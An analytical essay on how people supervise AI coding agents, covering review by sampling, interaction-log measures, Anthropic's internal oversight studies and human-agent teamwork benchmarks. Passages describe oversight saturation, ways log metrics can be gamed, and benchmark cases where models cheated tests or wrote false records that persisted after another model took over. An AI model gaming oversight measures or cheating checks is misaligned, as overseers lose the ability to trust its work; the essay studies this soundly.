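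Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each agent separately can be optimal in general. An agent with ten minutes of other work can put off a question that long without losing time, provided the engineer is free by then. That depends on the other agents' questions, so the agent may do better to ask early and keep working. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing a person. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18–31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that each search's probability of success is known. An engineering team would have to estimate those probabilities from its own logs.

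### Errors that raise no request

An agent that is repairing the wrong file without detecting its mistake doesn't join the queue for human attention. Olsen and Goodrich saw the same problem with robots, which could move quickly towards a target while heading into a dead end. Such a robot does well on any measure of current progress, and the time it spends going the wrong way counts as neglect time.

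To find silent errors, the engineer has to check agents that haven't asked for help. If she goes round six agents and spends 4 minutes on each, a round takes 24 minutes, and an error that starts at a random moment runs for 12 minutes on average before she gets to it. With twelve agents, the average is 24 minutes. She can shorten the round by spending less time on each agent, but then she will miss more errors.

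She will also understand each job less well than if she had done it herself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises research which found that people monitoring automated systems detect failures later than people actively in control, and need time to reconstruct what the system was doing before they can step in. In studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than their experience. An engineer supervising ten agents has the least time to intervene when she most needs to work out what has happened.

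*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a general condition it calls "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review, and reviewers come to trust the output, tire of approval requests and gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. This can begin long before any visible failure, and the reviewers themselves may not notice. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said that they chose to check less when the stakes were low or time was short, which is often sensible. But some also described lapses that they recognised only afterwards, including one who had stopped checking and didn't realise it until an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

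### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed figures on a workplace with many agents come from Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. They found that by August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

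These ratios depend on how the researchers counted. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, they counted the time agents spent generating text and using tools, added the hours of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job), and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For employees, they multiplied the headcount by 40 hours a week. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, notes that the 6 to 1 figure excludes fully autonomous agents. That ratio amounts to 240 agent-hours a week per employee, but it doesn't mean that each employee watches six agents. Fewer than two agents could supply those hours by running day and night, and one agent with five subagents could supply them in a 40-hour week.

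Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. That is plausible, but a waiting agent costs little, and people may open more sessions than they need at once. Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

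The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They assumed 0.75 words per token, the unit in which language models produce text, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for a week of output:

| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
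| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Reading all of it would take an engineer more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimate exaggerates the problem because nobody needs to read every line of a test log. But it also leaves out the extra time needed to check a program, which takes longer than reading the same number of words of prose.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and having one agent review another. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. An automatic classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The figures do not measure working hours, and a one-line summary may not reveal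 whether a plan was for another agent or for a colleague.

Wilmers and colleagues compared code that people's agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand, in the same month and the same folder. Coworkers deleted or reversed both about equally often within 90 days. This is mildly reassuring, since faulty code might pile up if oversight were failing badly. But the measure misses faults that nobody has found, and people may have given agents the easier work.

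Anthropic is also unusual. It sells these agents, and its staff are under pressure to use them for everything. It tripled in size during the year of the study, which makes it hard to separate the effects of agents from those of growth. It has published totals and charts but no raw data that outsiders could check. A firm whose employees each run one agent for an hour a day does not yet have the same shortage of attention, though the researchers present Anthropic as an early indicator of what may happen elsewhere.

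### Review by sample

An engineer with ten hours a week to review 424 hours of agents' output will see about 2% of it. An automated reviewer can screen the rest, but she may still want to check some of the work herself and will have to choose which parts.

Suppose she checks each output with probability *s*, and *k* of the outputs are faulty. A given faulty output escapes her sample with probability 1 − *s*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. The chance that she checks at least one is therefore

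1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*.

If a supervisor's agents make 400 changes in a week, 8 of them faulty, and she checks a random 10%, the chance that she checks at least one faulty change is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Checking 20% raises it to 83%. To reach 95%, she would have to check 31%, or about 124 changes.

| Faulty outputs | Chance of checking at least one, at *s* = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 8 | 57% |
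| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

A supervisor may check a faulty output and miss the fault. If she checks a random share *s* of the outputs and recognises the fault in a faulty output with probability *r*, her chance of finding at least one of *k* faults is 1 − (1 − *sr*)*ᵏ*. In a week with 8 faults, if she checks 10% of the outputs and has a catch rate of 50%, that chance is only 34%.

Sampling also misses most faults. A 10% sample includes an average of 0.8 of the 8 faulty changes, and the other 7.2 go to customers. Sampling is useful mainly because finding one fault can lead to others. If she finds that an agent has been rounding prices wrongly, she can search all 400 changes for the same mistake and correct the agent's instructions. Sampling works well for faults that recur and do little damage before somebody finds them.

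She can do much better by choosing what to check. Suppose 360 of the 400 changes are routine and would cost $100 each if faulty, while the other 40 affect the database and would cost $5,000 each. In both groups, 2% are faulty. The expected loss is 7.2 × $100 = $720 from the routine changes and 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000 from the database changes. She has time to check 40 changes, and we assume for simplicity that she catches every fault in them before it does harm.

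| How she uses 40 checks | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|
| 10% of everything | $472 |
| All the database changes | $4,000 |

If some checks take longer than others, she should rank them by the loss she expects to prevent per minute, which is *prL* divided by the minutes the check takes.

She shouldn't ignore the routine changes altogether, because her estimate of their risk may be wrong or go out of date when the model changes. Four extra checks a week, chosen at random, come to 52 in a quarter. If 2% of routine changes are faulty, she has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. If the fault rate has risen to 10%, she is almost certain to see one. She should calculate the fault rate for each group separately, since a sample with extra database changes doesn't represent the agents' work as a whole.

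For a single disastrous action, *k* is 1 and the formula reduces to *s*. If an agent emails the customer list to a stranger, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing that email, and any check after it is sent comes too late. Such actions still need to be approved beforehand or prohibited.

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed divide their attention in this way. At Gusto, a business software company, a cloud engineer switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the platform team's manager lets his agents research and write code without permission prompts, but has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

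## What interaction logs can show

Random audits and planted commands take time and money, but every agent session also leaves a log. The software that runs the checkout agent records when the agent starts and stops, which mode it is in and what the engineer types. *Turn length* is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The *automatic-approval rate* is the share of sessions in which the agent needs no permission for its actions. The *intervention rate* is how often a person interrupts, corrects or takes over from the agent, per turn or per session. A company can also count the agent's clarifying questions and time how long people take to answer permission prompts.

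All of these measure activity rather than whether the agent's work was right, so a change in any of them can have good or bad causes.

### How long agents work alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product people use mostly for programming. The API, through which thousands of customers build their own agents on Claude, covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link actions there into sessions, so it analysed each action separately.

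The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, but better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that users trusted the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

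A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so an average user would see one of these very long turns about once in 250 sessions. A figure this far from the middle can rise without anybody trusting an agent more. Suppose most turns are short, but a share *s* are long jobs that average 20 minutes and vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). The 99.9th percentile is then about

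20 × ln(*s*/0.001) minutes.

If long jobs become more common, rising from one turn in 300 to one in 100, perhaps because different customers have signed up, this figure rises from 24 minutes to 46 even though the long jobs take no longer than before. The median stays at about 45 seconds.

Long turns can also be mostly waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used Claude Code logs from other companies, put the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes. Among the few longest runs the researchers examined, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated test and release process, and another was checking something every ten minutes and producing no output. The longest turns in this data also grew when a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out, whereas those in Anthropic's data lengthened smoothly.

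Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, because the longest turns last about 42 minutes, while METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures aren't directly comparable, since an agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

### From approving to monitoring

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns for people with about ten sessions to around 9% for experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

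This is plausible, since people who interrupt an agent must be paying it some attention. However, the two averages may describe different sessions. Suppose 40% of sessions ran on automatic approval and nobody watched them. If people interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60%, the overall rate would still be 9%, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns on average. The claim about monitoring depends on how often people interrupt the automatically approved sessions.

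Longer turns also leave more time for interruptions. A user with a 5% chance of interrupting in any given minute will interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and almost 10% of two-minute turns, even though she watches both equally closely.

New users can also correct the agent by refusing a permission prompt. If each turn contains four prompts and a user refuses 3% of prompts, she refuses at least one in about 11% of turns (1 − 0.97⁴). If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she steps in on about 16% of turns in total. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns steps in on fewer turns, even though she interrupts nearly twice as often.

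The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

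Some interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 14%, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

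Users make most of their objections after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code's users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 46% of turns. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these objections.

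People also oversee agents in ways that interruption counts don't measure. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described planning with the agent before a run as well as monitoring it in real time. An engineer who plans carefully may interrupt less because she has less reason to. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that some users inspected the agent's steps often, while others cared mainly about the final outcome and trusted the agent with the rest. Anthropic's description may therefore fit only some experienced users.

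Checks that appear in a log may be useless. *Looks Fine to Me* traced 71 attempts at tasks in which the agent's work contained a silent defect, and in 23 of them found only generic checks, such as rerunning an example that wouldn't necessarily expose the defect.

### Questions and approval times

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic thinks the increase suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments.

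In Baumann and colleagues' data, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their participants were early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies cover different periods, so both results may be right. But it would be unwise to assume that agents generally stop themselves more often than people stop them.

A change in the number of questions is just as ambiguous. The agent may have become better at noticing gaps, or its users may be writing vaguer instructions.

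Long approval times are weak evidence of careful review, because a prompt that stays open for ten minutes may have spent nearly all of that time behind another window. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents at Anthropic spend most of an interactive session waiting for a person. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read forty lines in one second, though that may be long enough for a familiar one-line command.

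### Scores for a million actions

Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 randomly chosen actions from its public API on 1-to-10 scales for risk and autonomy. It then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Releasing corrections to live web applications, which is the checkout agent's job, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged only 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

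About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

These figures are reassuring, but they depend on Claude's judgment of its own actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In their checks, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so they treat the estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Customers may also review the work later, outside the API, where Anthropic can't observe it.

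The scores don't measure expected loss either. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing actions. Even the 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample, and the average risk doesn't measure how much damage the worst of them could have done.

Outsiders have few ways to check such findings. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says a handful of labs hold the data on real use. It describes a pilot in which three groups of outside researchers designed their own studies and analysed the results, but Anthropic collected the data.

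### Fewer interventions per session

Anthropic also studied how its own staff used Claude Code between August and December 2025. The average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this to mean that its staff gave the agent more autonomy and got better results.

The fall could come from a better agent, easier work or less attentive people. Suppose the agent makes *m* mistakes per session and the user notices and corrects a share *a* of them. She then intervenes *ma* times, and *m*(1 − *a*) mistakes remain. With invented values for *m* and *a*, two very different Decembers produce the same log:

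| | Mistakes per session | Share corrected | Interventions | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6.0 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, better agent or easier work | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, less attentive user | 6.0 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The doubled success rate is good evidence that the agent improved. If the agent had stayed the same and people had merely stopped correcting it, success on hard tasks should have fallen. But the agent may have improved while people also corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. If it made 4.1 mistakes per session and people corrected 80% of them, they would again intervene 3.3 times, but 0.8 mistakes would remain, more than in August.

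Those extra mistakes would lower the success rate only if Claude, the grader, found them. The transcript may not show a mistake that neither the agent nor the user noticed. Anthropic's June study counted a user's explicit approval as a sign of success and pushback as a sign of failure. If Claude relied on similar signs in the earlier study, users who checked less would have made the agent look more successful.

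The success rate also covers only the hardest of four categories of sessions, while the number of interventions appears to be an average over all four. Staff could have stopped watching the easy jobs while still watching the hard ones as closely as before.

There is some evidence against easier work as the explanation for the fall from 5.4 to 3.3. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compared internal transcripts from February and August 2025. The number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the average estimated task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. However, this comparison covers the six months before that fall, and the kind of work can change as well as its difficulty.

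According to Anthropic's June study, the share of sessions that Claude Code users in general spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. If repair sessions needed eight interventions each and other sessions needed four, the smaller share of repairs would cut the average from 5.3 to 4.8, about a quarter of the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff.

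Data from outside Anthropic give some reason to worry that people examine code less closely when agents write nearly all of it. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, users kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. Users pushed back about equally often in both cases. The code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, roughly three times the rate for shared work. The researchers say that users may have kept more lines because the code was better or because they examined it less. The security results fit the second explanation better, although the projects may have differed and an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses.

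### Telling the explanations apart

Each measure becomes more useful alongside a second one that would change under one explanation but not under the other.

| Measure | Usual reading | Rival explanation | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest turns get longer | Users trust the agent more | More long jobs, or more idle waiting | Active minutes per turn, for the same users and kinds of job |
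| Automatic approval rises | Users have learned to trust the agent | A new default, or different users | Share of users who change the setting themselves, followed over time |
| Interruptions per turn rise | Experienced users monitor the agent | Longer turns, or fewer prompts to refuse | Interruptions per active minute in automatically approved sessions |
| Interventions per session fall | The agent is better | Easier work, or less attention | Faults that an independent audit finds in finished work |
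| Clarifying questions rise | The agent recognises its uncertainty | Vaguer instructions, or needless questions | Share of answers that change what the agent does |
| Approval takes longer | People read carefully | The prompt waited in a queue | Time the prompt was in view, and the catch rate on planted commands |
| Average risk score is low | Agents do safe work | The model misjudges risk, or the average hides rare dangers | Recorded losses, and human ratings of a random sample |

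A small audit can detect a serious loss of attention. In the example of the two Decembers, 20 finished sessions would contain about 7 remaining mistakes if the agent had improved and about 54 if the user had stopped paying attention. An auditor who found only half of the mistakes would still see a clear difference. She should compare sessions of similar difficulty, because easier work would also leave fewer mistakes.

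The automatic-approval rate has become harder to interpret since Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026. A user in auto mode may have chosen it or may never have opened the settings. Auto mode also differs from the unreviewed approval that the February study counted, because it has an automated reviewer. Manual mode can be misleading too, because many users have standing rules that let commands run without a prompt.

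### When a measure becomes a target

If the engineer's manager wants fewer than three interventions per session, the engineer can split every session in two, which lowers the average from 5.4 to 2.7 without changing the work. She can also leave the agent's smaller mistakes uncorrected. If the manager instead wants more interruptions as proof of vigilance, the engineer can occasionally stop the agent and then tell it to carry on.

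The other measures are as easy to distort. An agent can lengthen its turns by waiting for a timer, and a software company can raise the rate of automatic approval overnight by changing the default. A reviewer who must spend thirty seconds on each prompt can ignore it for most of that time. An agent rewarded for asking questions may ask unnecessary ones.

Pairing a log measure with an audit makes such tricks less useful. Splitting sessions doesn't reduce the number of faulty releases, and letting mistakes pass increases it. People can game the audit too, particularly if they choose which of their own work is sampled.

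Companies that publish their oversight figures will have more reason to make them look good. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions, and gives a first set of figures from inside Anthropic. The company also plans to have independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company, with access to internal data. The evaluators could make the figures harder to manipulate by choosing the audit samples themselves.

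## Whether the person and the agent do better together

An audit of finished work shows how many faults remain, but not whether the engineer's involvement made them fewer. To find that out, a company has to compare the team with each of its members working alone. If *T* is the team's score on a set of tasks, *H* the person's score alone and *A* the agent's score alone, their complementarity is

*T* − max(*H*, *A*).

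It is positive only when the two do better together than either would alone.

Suppose the engineer and her agent diagnose 100 faults in the checkout service. Working alone, she finds the right cause of 60 and the agent finds the right cause of 80. When the agent proposes a cause and she makes the final decision, they get 74 right. The complementarity is 74 − 80 = −6, so the shop would have had six more correct diagnoses if she had accepted every proposal. She still has good reason to like the arrangement, because she gets 14 more right with the agent than alone.

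| | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal right | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Agent's proposal wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

She corrected 8 of the agent's mistakes and spoiled 14 of its right answers. If *s* is the share of its mistakes that she corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that she spoils, the team's lead over the agent is

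(1 − *A*)*s* − *Aw*.

For the team to do better than the agent alone, *s* has to be more than four times *w* if the agent is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times *w* if it is right 95% of the time. The engineer therefore has to be much more selective about overruling the agent as it improves.

A negative result doesn't settle whether she should be involved. The score counts every diagnosis equally, and one of her eight corrections might have saved the customer database. A six-point difference is also hard to detect. If the company tested the agent and the team on separate sets of faults, it would need about 770 faults in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it recorded the agent's proposal before she changed it, it could score both on the same faults, and about 470 would be enough.

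### Experiments from before today's agents

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two as a team. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper expresses the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

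| Comparisons | Team minus the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although creative tasks did go significantly better than decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often needs both an idea, which may come from the person, and a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI does well.

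The last two rows show a larger difference. In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time at two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, so the people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

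These findings are discouraging for permission prompts, because approving or refusing an action is a choice between fixed options, and the agent now outperforms the person on many tasks. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, and only three experiments divided the work into separate parts beforehand. The average effect in those three was positive, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

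The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it uses the higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores, which chance tends to inflate. If the two are equally good and each score has a standard error of four points, the higher score will overstate their ability by about two points on average. The analysis also leaves out any task that the person or the AI couldn't attempt alone, which excludes much of what people now use agents for, such as a repair that the agent can't specify and the engineer doesn't have time to write.

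### Failures rescued and successes broken

The main recent studies of agents each leave out at least one of the three scores. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, compared agents working alone with agents working alongside a person, but never measured the person alone. They used 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. The "person" was a language model, GPT-4.1, playing a human partner. One of their measures is the rescue rate:

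rescue rate = tasks that failed alone but succeeded with a person / tasks that failed alone.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for GPT-4.1 as the agent. A broken task is one that the agent solved alone but failed with its partner.

| Domain | Tasks | Solved alone | Rescued | Broken | Solved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
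| Coding | 115 | 45 | 24 | 9 | 60 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 |

The partner rescued 24% of the tasks the agent had failed alone but spoiled 24% of those it had solved alone, and the rescue rate doesn't count the spoiled tasks. The team solved many more tasks than the agent alone only because the agent alone failed most of them. With the same two rates, an agent that solved 80% of its tasks alone would solve only about 65% with a partner.

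Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only once in each setting. An agent that tried again alone would also solve some tasks it had failed and fail some it had solved, and a second solo run would show how many. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the agent working alone lacked facts that only the customer knew, so the rescues there partly measure the value of those facts.

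More human involvement does not always help. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the partner took 41% of the steps on coding tasks and the success rate stayed at 1.7%. When the partner volunteered information to GPT-4.1 at a fixed point, the agent solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed under equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved under that arrangement. Wu and colleagues traced the harm to information that came too early or was redundant.

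They also scored the collaboration itself. GPT-4.1, now acting as the judge, rated whether the agent's questions were precise, necessary and not repetitive, and whether the agent acted on feedback. On coding tasks, the average was 0.99 for questions but only 0.20 for the use of feedback. On research tasks, the averages were 0.71 and 0.54. Each average covers only runs in which the agent asked a question or received feedback. An agent that asked one excellent question in a hundred tasks would get a perfect score for its questions, whereas benchmarks devoted to clarifying questions also count missing information the agent failed to ask about. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting how often agents asked questions and how often they received feedback.

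In these results, GPT-4.1 plays the agent, the person and the judge. Changing only the simulated person's manner moved coding success by up to 22 percentage points, more than the 13 points gained by adding a partner. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) warns that simulated people probably show too little human fatigue, emotion and bias. It recommends using them for quick early tests and using real participants before deployment. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluations often ignore the burden on the human, which a simulated person doesn't feel.

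### Task success multiplied by collaboration quality

An agent can finish the job and still be a bad partner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLI*, therefore multiply two scores:

*J* = *R* × *S*,

where *R* is the share of tasks whose results pass an automatic test and *S* is the quality of the collaboration. They wrote two versions of 101 command-line tasks. In one, the agent gets complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals them gradually, changes some requirements and sets occasional traps, such as a casual request to bundle up sensitive files.

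To calculate *S*, the researchers sort these moments into types of situation. The agent handles a situation correctly only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. It scores 1 for a type if it does so in at least 75% of the tasks where that type arises, and 0 otherwise. *S* averages these scores across five areas: making its work understandable, accepting redirection, checking its work and recovering from errors, being honest about risks and limits, and safety.

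Claude Opus 5 got the highest joint score (*J* = 37.6%), with *R* = 62.4% and *S* = 60.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 49.5% of the tasks but had a joint score of 8.5%. Of all the interactive runs that produced a correct result, 91% failed at least one collaboration check.

Because *J* multiplies *R* by *S*, an agent can't make up for poor collaboration with correct results, but *J* is not the share of tasks that the agent did both correctly and cooperatively. If *R* and *S* are both 50%, *J* is 25%, whether the agent cooperated well in the tasks it solved or only in the ones it failed. The 75% threshold also exaggerates small differences. An agent that handles every type of situation correctly 74% of the time gets *J* = 0, while one that does so 75% of the time gets *J* = *R*. Because safety is only a fifth of *S*, an agent could fail every safety situation and still score 80%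 for collaboration. A company choosing an agent to work on live systems should look at the safety score separately.

In the paired tasks, agents in Claude Code passed 47.4% of tasks with complete instructions and 46.8% when the scripted user gave the instructions gradually. Although the pass rates were close, 17.9% of runs went from failure to success and 18.5% went from success to failure. The scripted user had no information beyond the complete instructions, so the test shows how well agents cope with a changing request rather than what a person adds.

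Agents followed the latest request well but were worse at keeping to earlier ones. They passed 98.8% of situations where the user changed the requirements several times, but only 54.4% of those where they had to keep to an earlier limit. If the engineer says at the start that the agent must not touch the payment code, she may need to repeat this after a few more requests. Withholding access to that code would be better.

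### Quality against cost

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, used sessions with real people. Most came from Collaborative Gym, a platform where people and agents plan trips, analyse tables or write up related research together. In another 42 sessions, people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a dataset and make a chart. The researchers define a session's productivity as

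*P* = *z*(*Q*) − *z*(*C*),

where *Q* is the quality of the result and *C* is the cost of the interaction. The cost is the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the agent wrote, because reading is faster than writing. The function *z* converts each value into standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session with quality one standard deviation above average and cost one below it therefore scores 2.

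Equally good results can take very different numbers of tokens. Two travel plans in the top quality group used 854 and 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. More interaction correlated with better write-ups of related research (0.55) but worse charts (−0.48), so a company shouldn't reward short or long sessions across all tasks.

In the most productive quarter of sessions, the agent asked for information or clarification in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. Users in the least productive quarter had to correct misunderstandings almost four times as often. This fits the advice that agents should ask early, but Imai and colleagues only observed these sessions, so the questions may not have caused the higher productivity. A clear request might make both the questions and the work easier.

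A language model graded the quality. Two of the researchers also scored a sample of the Collaborative Gym results and all 42 charts, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 and 0.74. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.81, so the model was a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human graders.

Subtracting cost from quality can hide a bad result. A session two standard deviations below average on both quality and cost scores 0, and so does one that is two above average on both. A low cost may make up for poor quality in a holiday plan, but not in a repair to payment code. The engineer should first set a minimum quality and then compare the costs of sessions that meet it.

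The main analysis also leaves out 44 of the 228 Collaborative Gym sessions because they produced no final result, though those sessions may have wasted the most effort. Since *P* only compares sessions with one another, it doesn't show whether the person would have done better alone.

### Teamwork on tasks the agent can solve alone

When a team fails, the agent may have been a poor teammate or unable to do the task. To distinguish these causes, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, first have each model attempt 240 tasks alone, with all the facts. The model then does the same tasks in a small team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a crucial fact. Its score in each of eight areas is its average result on the team tasks, counting only those it solved alone.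 The overall score is the average of the eight area scores.

The teams included scripts and other models instead of real people. Code checked the final outcomes, while language models labelled the messages to decide what the scripted teammate would say next. Two people labelled a sample of 40 messages and agreed with the models' labels 82.5% of the time.

At default settings, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score of the 19 models, at 76.6. GPT-6 Astra's eight scores average 76.5, but the two models have different weaknesses:

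| Area | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | 100 | 100 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | 98 | 97 |
| Taking over another model's work | 98 | 84 |
| Sharing and seeking information | 94 | 91 |
| Taking initiative | 73 | 87 |
| Keeping the team on track | 67 | 94 |
| Emotional intelligence | 53 | 43 |
| Handling conflict | 30 | 16 |

An engineer who switches models halfway through a repair should care most about how well the new one takes over. In those tests, a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record before the new model took over. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of them the cheat was still in the final code.

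The low scores for conflict, by contrast, reflect only a small loss in the value of the deals. The tests required models to insist on the best deal for the whole team, and the flagship models usually gave in to a pushy teammate, but their deals were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average.

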